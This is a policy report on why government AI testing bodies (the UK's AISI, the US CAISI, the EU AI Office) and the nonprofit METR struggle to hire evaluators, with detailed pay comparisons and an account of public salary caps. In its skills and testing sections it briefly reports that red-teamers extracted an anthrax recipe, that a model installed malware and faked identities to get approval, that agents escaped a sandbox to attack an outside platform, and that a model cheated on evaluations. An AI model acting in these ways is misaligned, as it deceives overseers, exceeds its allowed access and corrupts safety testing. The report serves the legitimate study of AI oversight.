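# Government pay gaps and the scarcity of qualified AI evaluators

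## Who tests frontier models for governments, and what skills do they need?

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The handful of companies that train them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are known as frontier labs. Since 2023 several governments have set up offices to test these models. Governments struggle to hire evaluators, the people who design, run and interpret the tests, because the labs want many of the same people and pay several times a public salary.

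NIST, the US standards agency, describes an evaluation as assessing and comparing how AI models perform on different tasks. Governments often test models on harmful tasks. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a New York Times report published in The Indian Express, follows four experts in London who tried to get a chatbot to explain how to make anthrax. The chatbot refused at first, but after the experts used a custom algorithm to send it thousands of automated prompts, it produced a list of materials and a step-by-step recipe. This is red-teaming, the specialists' term for attacking a system to find its weak points.

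In other tests, evaluators give a model a long task and some freedom to see what it does. They remove many of the restrictions in the public version and set the model a problem, such as finding flaws in software. Eastern Eye's *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours* recounts a test of Mythos, an Anthropic model, which, without being told to, reportedly tried to install malicious software and invented fake identities so that people would approve its actions. The researchers stopped the test after about an hour.

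The labs run tests like these themselves, but a lab that finds a serious problem has to weigh it against a launch date. Rishi Sunak, who created the British institute as prime minister, told the New York Times that companies "can't be left to mark their own homework". The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* gives another reason for governments to run their own tests, which is that ministers cannot make sensible rules for a technology they don't understand.

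Private evaluators could do some of this work, and the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI have encouraged it. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology nonprofit, asks in Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) what role that would leave for government testing. The same article gives a fair answer, which is that the labs can limit what a private evaluator sees or drop the evaluator altogether. A public body avoids that problem only if it has the legal power to insist on access, and most do not.

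### The testing bodies

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). AISI lists its tasks as testing leading models before and after release, informing policymakers about new capabilities and risks, and researching ways to reduce those risks. According to DSIT (2026), it has tested more than 30 advanced models. DSIT (2025) sets out its budget to 2030. AISI cannot approve or ban models, and it relies on voluntary agreements with labs for access. Events in autumn 2026 suggested that this access is not secure. According to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, the White House had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers pending an American review. By October, the AI minister had announced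 that AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He added that a country relying on other people's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

Its American counterpart is part of NIST, within the Commerce Department. It was also first called an AI Safety Institute, then became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). By October 2026, when CNA published *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, it had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). This report uses the older short form, CAISI. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that CAISI has completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, and that its agreements allow testing in classified settings. Developers often provide versions with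 safeguards reduced or removed. But as Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* points out, neither the labs nor the rest of the federal government has a legal duty to listen to CAISI, and no statute sets out its responsibilities.

The European Commission's AI Office is unusual in having enforcement powers. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*, quotes Commissioner Henna Virkkunen as saying that from that month companies would have to comply with requests for information and, where necessary, for access to a model. The Office can back these requests with fines, which for most breaches of the Act can reach €15 million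 or 3% of worldwide turnover, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*. A panel of 60 independent scientists supports the Office.

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a US nonprofit, is a useful comparison from outside government. Beth Barnes, who had worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, founded it in 2022. According to Business Standard, METR tests whether AI systems can carry out long tasks on their own and whether they behave in ways that would undermine safety measures. It has no public authority, but it is free to set its own salaries, which makes it a natural experiment in whether money alone attracts evaluators.

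**The four bodies: latest figures, 2026**

| Body | Mandate | Legal powers | All staff | Technical staff | Annual budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI (UK) | Test frontier models, research safeguards, inform government | None; voluntary agreements with labs | No full count; more than the technical staff | Over 100 (July, DSIT) | £60m planned for 2026/27, after £66m in 2025/26 (DSIT) |
| CAISI (US) | Test US and foreign models, mainly for national security risks | None; voluntary agreements with labs | Less than a third of AISI's (mid-2026, Transformer) | No separate count | $10m appropriation for fiscal 2026; about $15m with loan money (Transformer) |
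| AI Office (EU) | Enforce AI Act rules on general-purpose models | Compulsory information and model access; fines (since August) | Over 140 (mid-2026, Pisonero Hernández) | Most of the 40-plus in the safety unit (Pisonero Hernández) | No figure in the Commission's announcement |
| METR (US nonprofit) | Independent evaluation of frontier models | None | About 35 (September, Business Standard) | No separate count | No annual figure; about $71m in commitments over six months (Business Standard) |

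Transformer puts AISI's funding at almost six times CAISI's, while the Associated Press puts CAISI's at about one-eighth of AISI's. The estimates differ mainly because Transformer includes part of a loan. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* confirms that Congress gave CAISI $10 million for fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the previous two years. CAISI also has a $10 million loan from the government's Technology Modernization Fund, spread over two years, and Transformer adds half of it to reach about $15 million.

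The British figure also changed, from £66 million to £60 million. At the exchange rate implied in the New York Times report, £66 million is about $88 million, or 5.9 times $15 million, and £60 million is about $80 million, or eight times $10 million. Neither article explains the calculation, so this pairing is a reconstruction, though it reproduces both ratios. The eightfold ratio is better for a question about staffing because a two-year loan is a poor basis for a permanent salary.

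The New York Times figure of £360 million for AISI must be total backing over several years, since the official annual budgets are far smaller. The same report's figure of roughly 100 employees seems to cover only technical staff, because AISI also has policy, operations and strategy teams.

AISI and CAISI may get more money. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) promises AISI an additional £120 million but doesn't say over what period, so the yearly amount can't be calculated. A US House bill would give CAISI $20 million a year, though its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks it needs closer to $100 million.

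The EU's AI Office has over 140 people, most of whom do not test models. Its safety unit has over 40. The 71 people reported in Politis work in two of the office's units, one for regulation and compliance and one for the risks of the most advanced models. If the second is the safety unit, as its description suggests, the compliance unit has about 30 people. Only "the majority" of the safety unit has a technical background, so the number who could run a test themselves may be not much above 20.

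CAISI's size is the least certain of these figures. If Transformer counted AISI's staff as about 100, CAISI has about 30 people. If it used AISI's full payroll, CAISI has rather more. On a generous count, the four organisations together employ roughly 200 people who test frontier models.

### What a qualified evaluator can do

The anthrax test shows most of the skills involved. Somebody had to write the algorithm that sent thousands of prompts, connect it to the model and sort the replies. This is machine-learning engineering, and it gets harder when testers evaluate AI agents, which act over many steps and need an isolated environment. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped from such an environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets.

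Evaluators also need to be skilled at elicitation, which means getting a model to show the best performance it is capable of. In London, AISI's red team needed about six hours to get hacking tips out of what was then OpenAI's newest chatbot. The chatbot refused at first, and a team that stopped after one hour would have reported that the safeguards held. Poor elicitation nearly always makes a model look less capable, and so less dangerous, than it is.

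Evaluators need experimental design and statistics to judge what a test result shows. For example, a model that succeeds at a hacking task 14% of the time, or about one attempt in seven, would still fail 20 times in a row about 5% of the time (0.86 to the power of 20 is roughly 0.05). Twenty straight failures therefore cannot rule out a model that succeeds that often, and a much lower success rate would be enough for an attacker who can try a thousand times. The evaluator has to know this before choosing the number of runs.

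The team also needs someone who knows enough biology to judge whether the anthrax recipe would work and, for cyber tests, someone who can tell a serious intrusion from a textbook exercise. AISI recruits from intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies, and Virkkunen named cybersecurity in particular as the background of many technical people in Brussels.

The last skill, and the hardest to describe, is judging what a result shows. METR found that an unreleased OpenAI model had repeatedly cheated on difficult evaluations by getting at hidden information. Anyone who read only the scores would have mistaken the cheating for ability. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher on agent evaluations, gave the Associated Press an everyday example in which an agent books a flight correctly but makes a huge mistake along the way, which evaluators can find only by reading every step.

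A qualified evaluator can do professional work in at least one of these fields (engineering, elicitation, experimental design, or a subject such as cyber security or biology) and understands enough of the others to judge what a test has shown. Nobody needs to master every field, because a team can pair a microbiologist with an engineer, and this is a reason not to overstate the shortage.

Some pairs of skills are awkward to split between two people, though. Someone trying to elicit a dangerous answer from a model should notice when a reply is nearly right, which takes both subject knowledge and skill at elicitation. Someone building a test of an agent should foresee how the agent might cheat, which takes both engineering skill and scientific skepticism. These combinations are probably the scarce ones, because few university courses teach them together and people mostly learn them by working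 with frontier models, which until recently meant working at a lab.

Qualified evaluators are hard to spot in a job application. AISI gives technical candidates one or two skills assessments, such as a technical interview or a take-home coding test, followed by two to four interviews. A coding test measures engineering skill but may not show whether a candidate can evaluate a model well. Peter Wallich, a former AISI adviser, says in GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government* that well-meant civil service practices like name-blind recruitment and standardised panels can make it harder to identify niche technical talent.

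### What clearance and nationality rules add

Governments narrow the field further with nationality rules, though the AI Security Institute (AISI) can hire people of almost all nationalities for technical posts and sponsor their visas. The leader of its red team, Xander Davies, is American. Its non-technical posts follow the civil service nationality rules.

Vetting is more restrictive. Not every job needs it, but the two lower levels usually require at least two years of recent UK residence, and Developed Vetting, the most thorough level, usually requires ten or more. Wallich complains that this keeps experts who haven't lived in Britain long from sharing what they know in classified settings. A newly arrived engineer can therefore join AISI but be excluded from the discussions where their findings matter most.

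CAISI has stricter eligibility rules. A NIST vacancy notice for an AI research scientist there requires US citizenship, which excludes foreign nationals working in American labs and universities, no matter how much the job pays.

### Too little pay, or too few people?

The complaint that governments cannot find evaluators combines two claims. One is that public pay is too low. Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, told Congress in July 2026 that the experts needed for testing could easily earn more in the private sector, so recruiting them takes resources. On this view, qualified people exist but have taken other jobs, and a government that came close to matching the labs' offers would fill its posts.

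The other claim is that there are too few qualified people, whatever the pay. Barnes has said that METR raised substantial funds but still struggled to hire enough researchers, and that the problem was a shortage of talent rather than money. METR's salaries are close to those of the labs, which suggests that higher pay alone would not solve the problem. This evidence is not conclusive, because METR may have very high hiring standards, and labs also give their employees company shares. It is also one employer's account of her own vacancies.

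The right remedy depends on whether the obstacle is low pay or a shortage of qualified people. If it is pay, higher salaries would quickly add to public testing, mostly by drawing evaluators from the labs. If it is a shortage, higher salaries would mainly move evaluators between employers. A government that outbid METR would gain a tester, but the total number of testers would stay the same. More testing would then have to come from training new evaluators, which takes years, or from getting more work out of each one.

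Both claims can be true, to different degrees for different skills. Labs may not be competing to hire a biologist, while several want an engineer who is good at elicitation. Demand is also growing, and the AI Office alone expects about 40 more posts across its two enforcement units in 2027. Not all of those will be for testers, but even half of them would add about 10% to the roughly 200 people now doing this work across all four organisations.

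## How large is the pay gap?

A mid-career engineer in London would earn a salary about 1.6 times as high at a frontier lab as at AISI. With company shares included, the lab would pay 2.6 to 4.8 times as much, depending on the lab, or 2.2 to 3.8 times as much after tax. The AISI figures are reliable because AISI publishes salaries in its job notices, but the lab figures are much less reliable because they come mostly from what employees report to salary websites.

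### What the public bodies pay

The AI Security Institute (AISI) advertises technical salaries from £65,000 to £145,000, in five levels. Each salary combines a civil service base salary with a technical allowance, an extra payment for scarce skills. In AISI's *Research Scientist* notice of October 2025, the allowance made up more than half of the top package, at £76,230 on top of a base salary of £68,770. According to AISI's *Careers* page, staff receive the allowance in their ordinary pay cheque and can spend it as they like.

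AISI pays its employer pension contribution on the base salary only. The rate is 28.97%, according to *Agentic AI Risk Modelling and Mitigations*, another AISI notice with the same salaries. On a base of £68,770, that comes to £19,923 a year. Applying the rate to the full £145,000 would give £42,007 and overstate the package by about £22,000.

By August 2026, the AI Security Institute (AISI) had raised base salaries without raising total pay. Its *Expression of Interest* notice for work on controlling AI agents lists a top base salary of £74,605, up 8.5%, and an allowance of £70,395. AISI cut the allowance by the same amount as it raised the base, so the total stayed at £145,000 and a new recruit at this level gained only about £1,700 in pension contributions. At Level 3, the lowest of the five levels, the base rose from £35,720 to £39,850 while the total stayed at £65,000 to £75,000.

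Advertised pay has not changed for longer than that. An AI Safety Institute notice from April 2024 offered £105,000 to £135,000 for Levels 5 and 6, and the range is the same today. Prices have risen since, so the offer is now worth less.

The AI Security Institute's *Research Director* (2025) notice listed normal pay for senior technical staff as £105,000 to £145,000 but allowed for a higher salary in that post, which involved running one of three technical teams. Ordinary evaluators are paid at the standard levels, including those on the institute's cyber and autonomous systems team, which tests frontier models before release.

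NIST's *Member of Technical Staff, Frontier Assessment* (2026) offered $121,785 to $197,200 in February 2026 for someone at CAISI to evaluate US and foreign models. The post covered two of NIST's own grades, ZP-2210-IV and ZP-2210-V. For the lower grade, NIST asked for a year's experience equivalent to GS-12 on the General Schedule, the standard federal pay scale. For the higher grade, it asked for a year equivalent to GS-14, including leading technical teams.

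The job site that reposted the notice mistakenly called it a GS-12 post and gave a base range of $74,441 to $96,770, well below what NIST was offering. GS-12 was the level of experience an applicant needed, while the salary came from NIST's own grades. NIST's *Apply on USAJobs* advertised a similar CAISI job in December 2025 at $120,579 to $195,200, about 1% less at each end than NIST offered for the reposted job. The range was the same for Washington and San Francisco, though evaluators in San Francisco are the most likely to have the option of working at a lab.

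The EU AI Office pays the least. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* (September 2025) reports that recent job postings offered $55,000 to $120,000, based on the European Commission's fixed pay grades. However, EU staff pay an EU tax on their salaries instead of national income tax, and Transformer describes their tax obligations as minimal.

Differences in tax can close a fair amount of the gap. An AISI engineer on £110,000 (about $146,000) takes home roughly £72,000 ($96,000) after income tax and National Insurance. An AI Office specialist on $120,000, at the top of the office's range, would take home the same if deductions came to 20%, even though the engineer's salary is 22% higher before tax. A gap would remain for a specialist at the bottom of the range, and lower deductions do little to close the gap with lab salaries. Michael McNamara, an Irish member of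 the European Parliament who worked on the AI Act, told Transformer that the AI Office's salaries would count as good in almost any other sector but aren't competitive for people with AI expertise.

### What METR and the labs pay

METR's pay has climbed quickly in 2026. In March, its *Member of Technical Staff, Research* listed a base salary of $250,000 to $450,000. By June, METR (2026) was advertising its general technical post at $285,548 to $503,116 and was open to paying "much higher" for very experienced and exceptional researchers. An infrastructure engineer with at least eight years' experience could expect $285,548 to $428,581.

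In late August, METR advertised a more specialised post, *Member of Technical Staff, Cyberforensics*, with even higher pay of $402,048 to $578,583. The job involves spending weeks at a time inside frontier labs investigating incidents, such as AI agents attacking outside companies.

METR's advertised pay appeared to fall before this rise. It offered research engineers $180,000 to $420,000 in May 2024, then advertised a research post at $158,000 to $276,000 in April 2025. The jobs differ, so the two ranges don't establish a trend, but they show that a METR pay figure means little without its date.

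METR's *Member of Technical Staff, Evaluation Execution* describes the METR job most like a government evaluator's, with a salary of $286,000 to $503,000. The job involves running models on tasks, checking the transcripts for errors and writing up the results for regulators and others. It pays 2.3 times as much as CAISI's frontier assessment post at the bottom of the range and nearly 2.6 times as much at the top. The lowest salary for the METR job is 45% above the highest for the CAISI post.

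This is probably the cleanest comparison because the two jobs involve much the same work, both employers published the figures themselves, and neither can offer shares. The locations can also be close, since METR is in Berkeley and CAISI has advertised work in San Francisco.

Lab pay is harder to establish. A salary guide from Pin, a recruitment-software vendor, cites figures that employees reported to the website Levels.fyi. As of May 2026, OpenAI software engineers at level L5 reported $336,000 in base salary and $774,000 a year in shares. Senior software engineers at Anthropic reported $316,000 in base salary and $247,000 in shares.

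The OpenAI and Anthropic base salaries both fall within METR's range, which fits the claim on METR's *Careers* page that its base pay is competitive with the top labs. METR cannot match the shares. The OpenAI base is 1.7 times CAISI's highest advertised salary, and the Anthropic base is 1.6 times. With shares, the ratios are 5.6 and 2.9.

The best figures for labs in Europe come from *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026), a legal study of the EU AI Act. It puts base pay for senior technical staff at $241,000 to $422,000, with some roles above $724,000.

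**Advertised and reported pay for technical roles, per year**

| Employer | Role and place | Date | Salary | Shares | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Technical staff, all levels, London | August 2026 | £65,000–145,000 ($86,000–193,000) | None | AI Security Institute |
| CAISI | Frontier assessment, US | February 2026 | $121,785–197,200 | None | NIST |
| AI Office | Recent postings, Brussels | September 2025 | $55,000–120,000, lightly taxed | None | Transformer |
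| METR | Evaluation execution, Berkeley | August 2026 | $286,000–503,000 | None | METR |
| METR | Cyberforensics, Berkeley | August 2026 | $402,048–578,583 | None | METR |
| Labs' European offices | Senior technical staff, mainly London, Dublin and Munich | Published 2026 | $241,000–422,000 | Not counted | Gardhouse and colleagues |
| Anthropic | Senior software engineer | 2026 | $316,000 | $247,000 | Pin |
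| OpenAI | Software engineer, L5 | May 2026 | $336,000 | $774,000 | Pin |

The dollar figures for AISI assume $1.33 to the pound. AISI has a reputation for paying well by government standards, but at that rate its highest salaries are almost the same as those at CAISI, its American counterpart.

### The comparison in *Regulating AI Agents*

Gardhouse and colleagues compare base pay for senior technical roles at four kinds of employer. They report ranges of $52,000 to $109,000 at the AI Office, $126,000 to $175,000 at AISI, $200,000 to $340,000 at METR, and $241,000 to $422,000 in the labs' European offices. By these figures, the labs pay roughly four to four and a half times as much as the AI Office and about twice as much as AISI.

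The AI Office figures come from the Commission's official salary grades, and the AISI figures come from published civil service bands and AISI's own careers site. Gardhouse and colleagues calculated average salary bands for OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google from reports on Glassdoor and Levels.fyi, using only data from European offices. They then converted all the figures to dollars and left out pay in shares.

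The AISI figure looks too low. The top of the range is 1.39 times the bottom, almost the same ratio as between £145,000 and £105,000, the salary limits AISI gives for senior technical staff. If those were the inputs, the conversion used about $1.20 to the pound. At $1.33, the range would be $140,000 to $193,000, around a tenth higher, and the labs would pay between 1.7 and 2.2 times as much as AISI. The paper doesn't show its calculation, so this explanation is a guess, but the higher figures follow directly from AISI's notices.

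Those notices also show that "base" in the paper includes the technical allowance. The civil service base salary alone is at most £74,605, or about $99,000.

The paper's pay range for METR is out of date. Its upper end of $340,000 matches a METR job notice from July 2025, *Senior Software Engineer*, which offered up to $340,943. METR now pays up to $503,000 for the same sort of work, more than the top of the labs' European range. METR's staff are in Berkeley and the lab staff in the paper are in Europe, so these figures don't show that METR outbids the labs, but the paper's ordering of METR below the labs does depend on the year and the city.

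The claim that some European roles pay base salaries above $724,000 is doubtful. That figure is more than twice the base salary reported for an L5 engineer at OpenAI. Some very senior people may earn that much, but people reporting their pay on a salary website can easily enter their bonus or shares as base salary.

According to a footnote in the paper, AISI pays policy staff $49,000 to $74,000, while the labs' European offices pay approximately $199,000 to $290,000 for policy and legal roles together. The labs pay about four times as much, a gap about twice as wide as the one for technical staff. The AI Office pays its policy officers more than AISI does, on the same $52,000 to $109,000 range as its technical staff. AISI's relatively good position on technical pay is almost entirely due to the allowance, and staff who don't get it are about as far behind the labs as AI Office staff in Brussels.

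### A worked example

One example is a research engineer in London with several years' experience. An AISI job notice for research engineers covers Levels 4 to 6, with pay from £85,000 to £135,000. The midpoint of that range, £110,000, is also the midpoint of Level 5. On current scales, £61,620 of that is base salary and the rest is allowance.

AISI normally pays senior technical staff at Level 5 or above, so the fairest comparison for Level 5 is the bottom of the labs' senior range in Europe, $241,000 or about £181,000. On that comparison, the labs pay 1.6 times as much. Using AISI's £61,620 "base salary" instead would give a ratio of 2.9, a mistake that is easy to make when a source lists base pay in its own column.

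Total compensation also includes shares and employer pension contributions. Reported shares are worth about 78% of base salary for the senior Anthropic engineers and about 230% for the OpenAI engineers. These percentages are largely based on American figures. Applied to a London salary of £181,000, they give £141,000 and £417,000 a year in shares. A lab pension contribution of 8% of salary is a reasonable assumption, since METR matches its employees' retirement savings up to that level. AISI contributes 28.97% of £61,620, or £17,851.

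The last step deducts income tax and National Insurance at English rates for 2026/27. It counts shares as income in the year the employee receives them, leaves employer pension contributions untaxed until retirement, and ignores employees' own pension contributions.

**A mid-career research engineer in London: annual pay at AISI and at a lab**

| Measure | AISI, Level 5 | Lab with Anthropic's share proportion | Lab with OpenAI's share proportion |
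|---|---|---|---|
| Salary | £110,000 | £181,000 (1.6 times AISI) | £181,000 (1.6 times) |
| Salary, shares and employer pension | £128,000 | £337,000 (2.6 times) | £612,000 (4.8 times) |
| The same after tax | £90,000 | £197,000 (2.2 times) | £343,000 (3.8 times) |

The size of the gap depends more on which lab is compared than on whether pay is measured before or after tax. Shares account for nearly all of the spread. Without them, the lab's salary and pension together would be worth only 1.5 times AISI's, because AISI's pension contribution is larger in pounds even though it is calculated on barely half of the salary.

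Tax narrows the gap because the lab engineer loses 47% of each extra pound, but it also makes catching up expensive for AISI. Between £100,000 and £125,140, an employee gradually loses the tax-free personal allowance, so the effective income tax rate is 60%. AISI's middle levels overlap this band. An engineer who moves from the middle of Level 5 to the middle of Level 6 keeps about £8,300 of a £20,000 raise.

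Matching the lab's salary for 100 engineers like this one would cost AISI about £7 million a year before employer payroll taxes, or 12% of its planned £60 million budget for 2026/27. Matching the full package would cost about £21 million if shares made up the same proportion of pay as at Anthropic, and £48 million if they made up the same proportion as at OpenAI. A minister could defend a request for £7 million, but £48 million would take four-fifths of the budget, before any spending on computing.

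### Weak points in the figures

Salary websites rely on voluntary reports, and nobody knows whether the people who submit them are typical. The figures that Pin's guide relays also contain discrepancies. The OpenAI salary and shares add up to $1.11 million, but the guide gives total pay as $1.15 million without explaining the difference. At Anthropic, the senior engineers' pay comes to $563,000, which is less than the $600,000 that the guide gives as the company-wide median. Senior engineers may earn less than the median employee there, but the two numbers more likely come from different groups of people. An error of 10% either way would hardly change the conclusion, but it could change if the sample left out most of the lower-paid staff.

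Shares are the largest and least certain part of the gap. Employees usually receive them over several years and lose any they haven't yet received if they leave early. If the company isn't listed on a stock exchange, employees may also have to wait for it to arrange a sale, and until then the shares' value is an estimate based on what investors last paid. An engineer choosing between two offers might reasonably count the shares at half their stated value. In the worked example, that would cut the pre-tax pay ratio from 2.6 to 2.1 using Anthropic's proportion of shares, and from 4.8 to 3.2 using OpenAI's.

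Job notices can also understate the pay gap by a wide margin. Someone who joined a lab before its value multiplied may now hold shares worth far more than the stated award, and would give up the unvested part by moving to a public body.

Location affects salaries at both ends of the pay gap. The Berkeley and San Francisco salaries partly reflect the cost of living there, while rents in Brussels are well below London's. Applying American share proportions to a London salary may also overstate pay there, if labs give smaller share awards to their European staff.

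The comparison is also uncertain because there is no established way to compare the seniority of AISI's Level 5 and OpenAI's L5. A lab might hire the engineer in the worked example at a more junior level, which would shrink the gap. If the lab instead offered the middle of the European range, about £249,000, the ratio on salary alone would rise from 1.6 to 2.3.

The most famous pay offers are the least useful for measuring the pay gap. Pin's guide repeats a Wall Street Journal report that Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder of the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, joined Meta on a deal worth roughly $1.5 billion over six years. Meta called the description "inaccurate and ridiculous", though it didn't deny hiring him. *Meta Lures Talent With Sky-High Pay* cites a Wired report of packages worth up to $300 million over four years, which a Meta spokesperson said was false.

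If the Tulloch figure were right, it would come to $250 million a year, about three times AISI's annual budget. But labs make offers like these to a few people they expect to lead the development of new models, and a government hiring someone to run cyber tests is not competing with those offers.

Even the more ordinary lab figures cover software engineers and senior technical staff in general, without separating out the people who do evaluations, and they can't be used to estimate what a lab would pay a microbiologist. For engineers who run tests, the best evidence of market pay is METR's job notices, which offer a little over twice what CAISI does.

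## Why are public salaries capped, and what gets round the caps?

CAISI's best-paid evaluators earn the maximum salary for ordinary federal staff. The General Schedule, the pay scale for most federal employees below executive rank, had a maximum of $195,200 in 2025 (Mahmood, 2026, *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*). That was also the top of the range in NIST's December 2025 notice for a CAISI job. NIST could not have offered a strong candidate another $50,000 in salary, even if it had the money.

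### How the three systems set pay

The General Schedule has 15 grades with ten steps each, plus a local supplement for expensive cities. Congress ties the maximum salary to the Executive Schedule, a separate scale for cabinet secretaries and other senior appointees. In San Francisco, where CAISI most needs the supplement, this cap cancels much of it for senior staff.

In the late 1980s Congress let NIST try a few broad pay bands in place of the 15 grades, and later made the arrangement permanent. Managers can start a good recruit high in a band and tie later raises to performance, which is quicker than waiting for the next step. But the bands stop at the same ceiling, so they help a 28-year-old engineer more than a senior one.

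British departments set pay for most grades themselves, within yearly limits from the Treasury and Cabinet Office on how much average pay can rise. High salaries need separate approval. In 2010 ministers began requiring the Chief Secretary to the Treasury to approve salaries above the prime minister's, which was £142,500 at the time. In 2018 they set the threshold at £150,000. AISI's top standard salary of £145,000 is just below the 2018 figure. That may be why the total did not change when AISI raised its base salaries, though this is a guess.

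The EU has the least flexibility on pay. Its Staff Regulations, a law that the European Parliament and the member states' governments adopt together, fix the pay for each grade and step. A yearly formula adjusts that pay for living costs and for what national governments pay their own officials. The Commission can offer an experienced specialist a higher grade, and it pays many foreign recruits an extra 16% for living abroad, but it can't raise the pay scale just for the AI Office.

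### What the caps are for

Pay scales protect staff from favouritism. If managers could set pay freely, two people doing the same work might earn very different amounts because one bargained harder or knew the boss. AISI already has a version of this problem, because a policy adviser there may earn half as much as an engineer.

Caps also control budgets. Departments that bid against each other for the same engineers would drive up salaries without adding to the supply, and a raise for one group soon brings requests from others. Public salaries are hard to cut if market pay falls.

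Politics also helps explain why legislators rarely lift the caps. The US president earns $400,000 a year, so an evaluator on $500,000 would earn a quarter more than the president. A minister or agency head would have to defend that to voters, most of whom have never heard of model evaluation. The president's salary is a weak basis for judging what an evaluator's work is worth, but the comparison is still politically awkward.

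### The exceptions

AISI's technical allowance, which makes up nearly half of its top salary, is the only exception here that clearly raises pay for a whole team of government evaluators. To pay above the normal limits, a British department generally needs the Treasury and Cabinet Office to approve a business case. According to AISI's job notices, its technical posts are outside the standard government pay framework for digital staff.

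US agencies can use several exceptions to the salary cap, but most of them are subject to another cap. Mahmood explains that an agency can pay yearly bonuses of up to 25% of salary, or 50% with approval from the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human resources agency. However, salary and bonuses together could not exceed $250,600 in 2025, the top of the Executive Schedule. Someone with a salary of $195,200 could therefore receive at most $55,400 in bonuses, or 28% of salary, so OPM's approval would add only $6,600.

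Special rates let OPM raise pay for occupations that agencies struggle to fill. These rates cannot go above the General Schedule's ceiling, so they cannot raise the pay of an evaluator who has already reached it.

Critical position pay allows even higher salaries. OPM, after consulting the White House budget office, can approve one for a post that needs exceptional expertise and is crucial to an agency's mission. The law allows up to 800 such posts across the government, and a salary above the top of the Executive Schedule needs the president's written approval. Mahmood recommends this route for certain AI roles. The two CAISI posts described earlier did not use it, since both salaries stopped at the ordinary ceiling.

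**Exceptions to normal pay and hiring rules**

| Exception | Who approves it | Maximum | Use for AI testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI technical allowance | Normally the Treasury and Cabinet Office | £70,395 at the top level; £145,000 in total | Yes, for technical staff |
| US bonuses | The agency up to 25% of salary; OPM up to 50% | $250,600 including salary (2025) | Not part of CAISI's advertised salaries |
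| US special rates | OPM | The General Schedule ceiling, $195,200 (2025) | No help to staff at the ceiling |
| US critical position pay | OPM, or the president for the highest salaries | No fixed limit with the president's approval | Not in the two CAISI notices |
| Excepted service | OPM, for the main categories | No extra pay by itself | Available for AI posts |
| Direct-hire authority | OPM | No extra pay | Common for federal AI posts |

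The last two rows are about hiring, though people often mistake them for ways to raise pay. Direct-hire authority lets an agency appoint a qualified person without the usual ranking of candidates when there is a severe shortage of them or a critical need. OPM has authorised it for technical AI jobs through 2028. The recruit starts sooner but on the same salary. Mahmood thinks it makes selecting candidates easier but that attracting them is the bigger problem.

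Excepted-service hiring takes a post out of the normal competitive system, so a manager can approach a particular person, but any higher pay has to come from another law. The Institute for Law & AI, a legal research organisation that studied how the US could bring in AI experts during a crisis, found that even expedited hiring routes, including one type of excepted service, routinely take three to six months.

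The Pentagon can hire a limited number of "highly qualified experts" outside the normal rules and pay them more than the regular range. Mahmood proposes letting other agencies hire up to 20 AI experts each on similar terms. Without such an authority or presidential approval, the best package CAISI can offer is about 12% below the lowest salary METR advertises for similar work.

### The financial regulators

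Congress has faced this problem before. In 1989, after hundreds of savings banks failed, it let the federal bank regulators leave the General Schedule and set their own pay. In 2002 it gave similar freedom to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees the stock market, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, and in 2010 to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau.

These agencies are supposed to keep their pay in line with each other, a much more modest aim than matching Wall Street. This stops them from poaching each other's staff and gives Congress a benchmark it can check. The main bank regulators also charge fees to the banks they supervise, so they can raise salaries without taking tax money from other programmes. CAISI lacks both their freedom over pay and their income from fees.

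The SEC's experience is some evidence that higher pay helps agencies keep staff. In 2001 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that about a third of the SEC's staff had left between 1998 and 2000, and that pay was a major reason. Turnover fell after the SEC began paying more. But the stock market had also crashed and private firms were hiring fewer people, so higher pay can't explain the whole drop.

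A randomised experiment in Mexico gives cleaner evidence. Dal Bó, Finan and Rossi (2013), in *Strengthening State Capabilities*, studied a government programme that advertised the same community development jobs at 5,000 pesos a month in some places and 3,750 in others. The higher salary attracted more able applicants, with no sign that they cared less about public service. It also made people about 15 percentage points more likely to accept an offer.

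This is good evidence that higher pay does not simply fill public offices with people motivated by money. It is weaker evidence of how many evaluators a raise would attract, because the Mexican programme could draw on a large pool of capable people, and a one-third raise at CAISI would still leave salaries below METR's.

### Letting a contractor employ the experts

A government can also avoid the caps by paying an outside organisation to employ the experts. The United States has done this since the Second World War through federally funded research and development centres, which universities, companies or nonprofits run for agencies under long-term contracts. A well-known example is NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which Caltech manages.

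The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda* proposes a centre like this for the Commerce Department. It would evaluate models, study their security risks and develop the science behind standards. Its staff would not be federal employees, so the General Schedule wouldn't apply. According to the proposal, total pay at AI companies is often twice the normal federal cap for new PhDs, and five times the cap or more for senior researchers.

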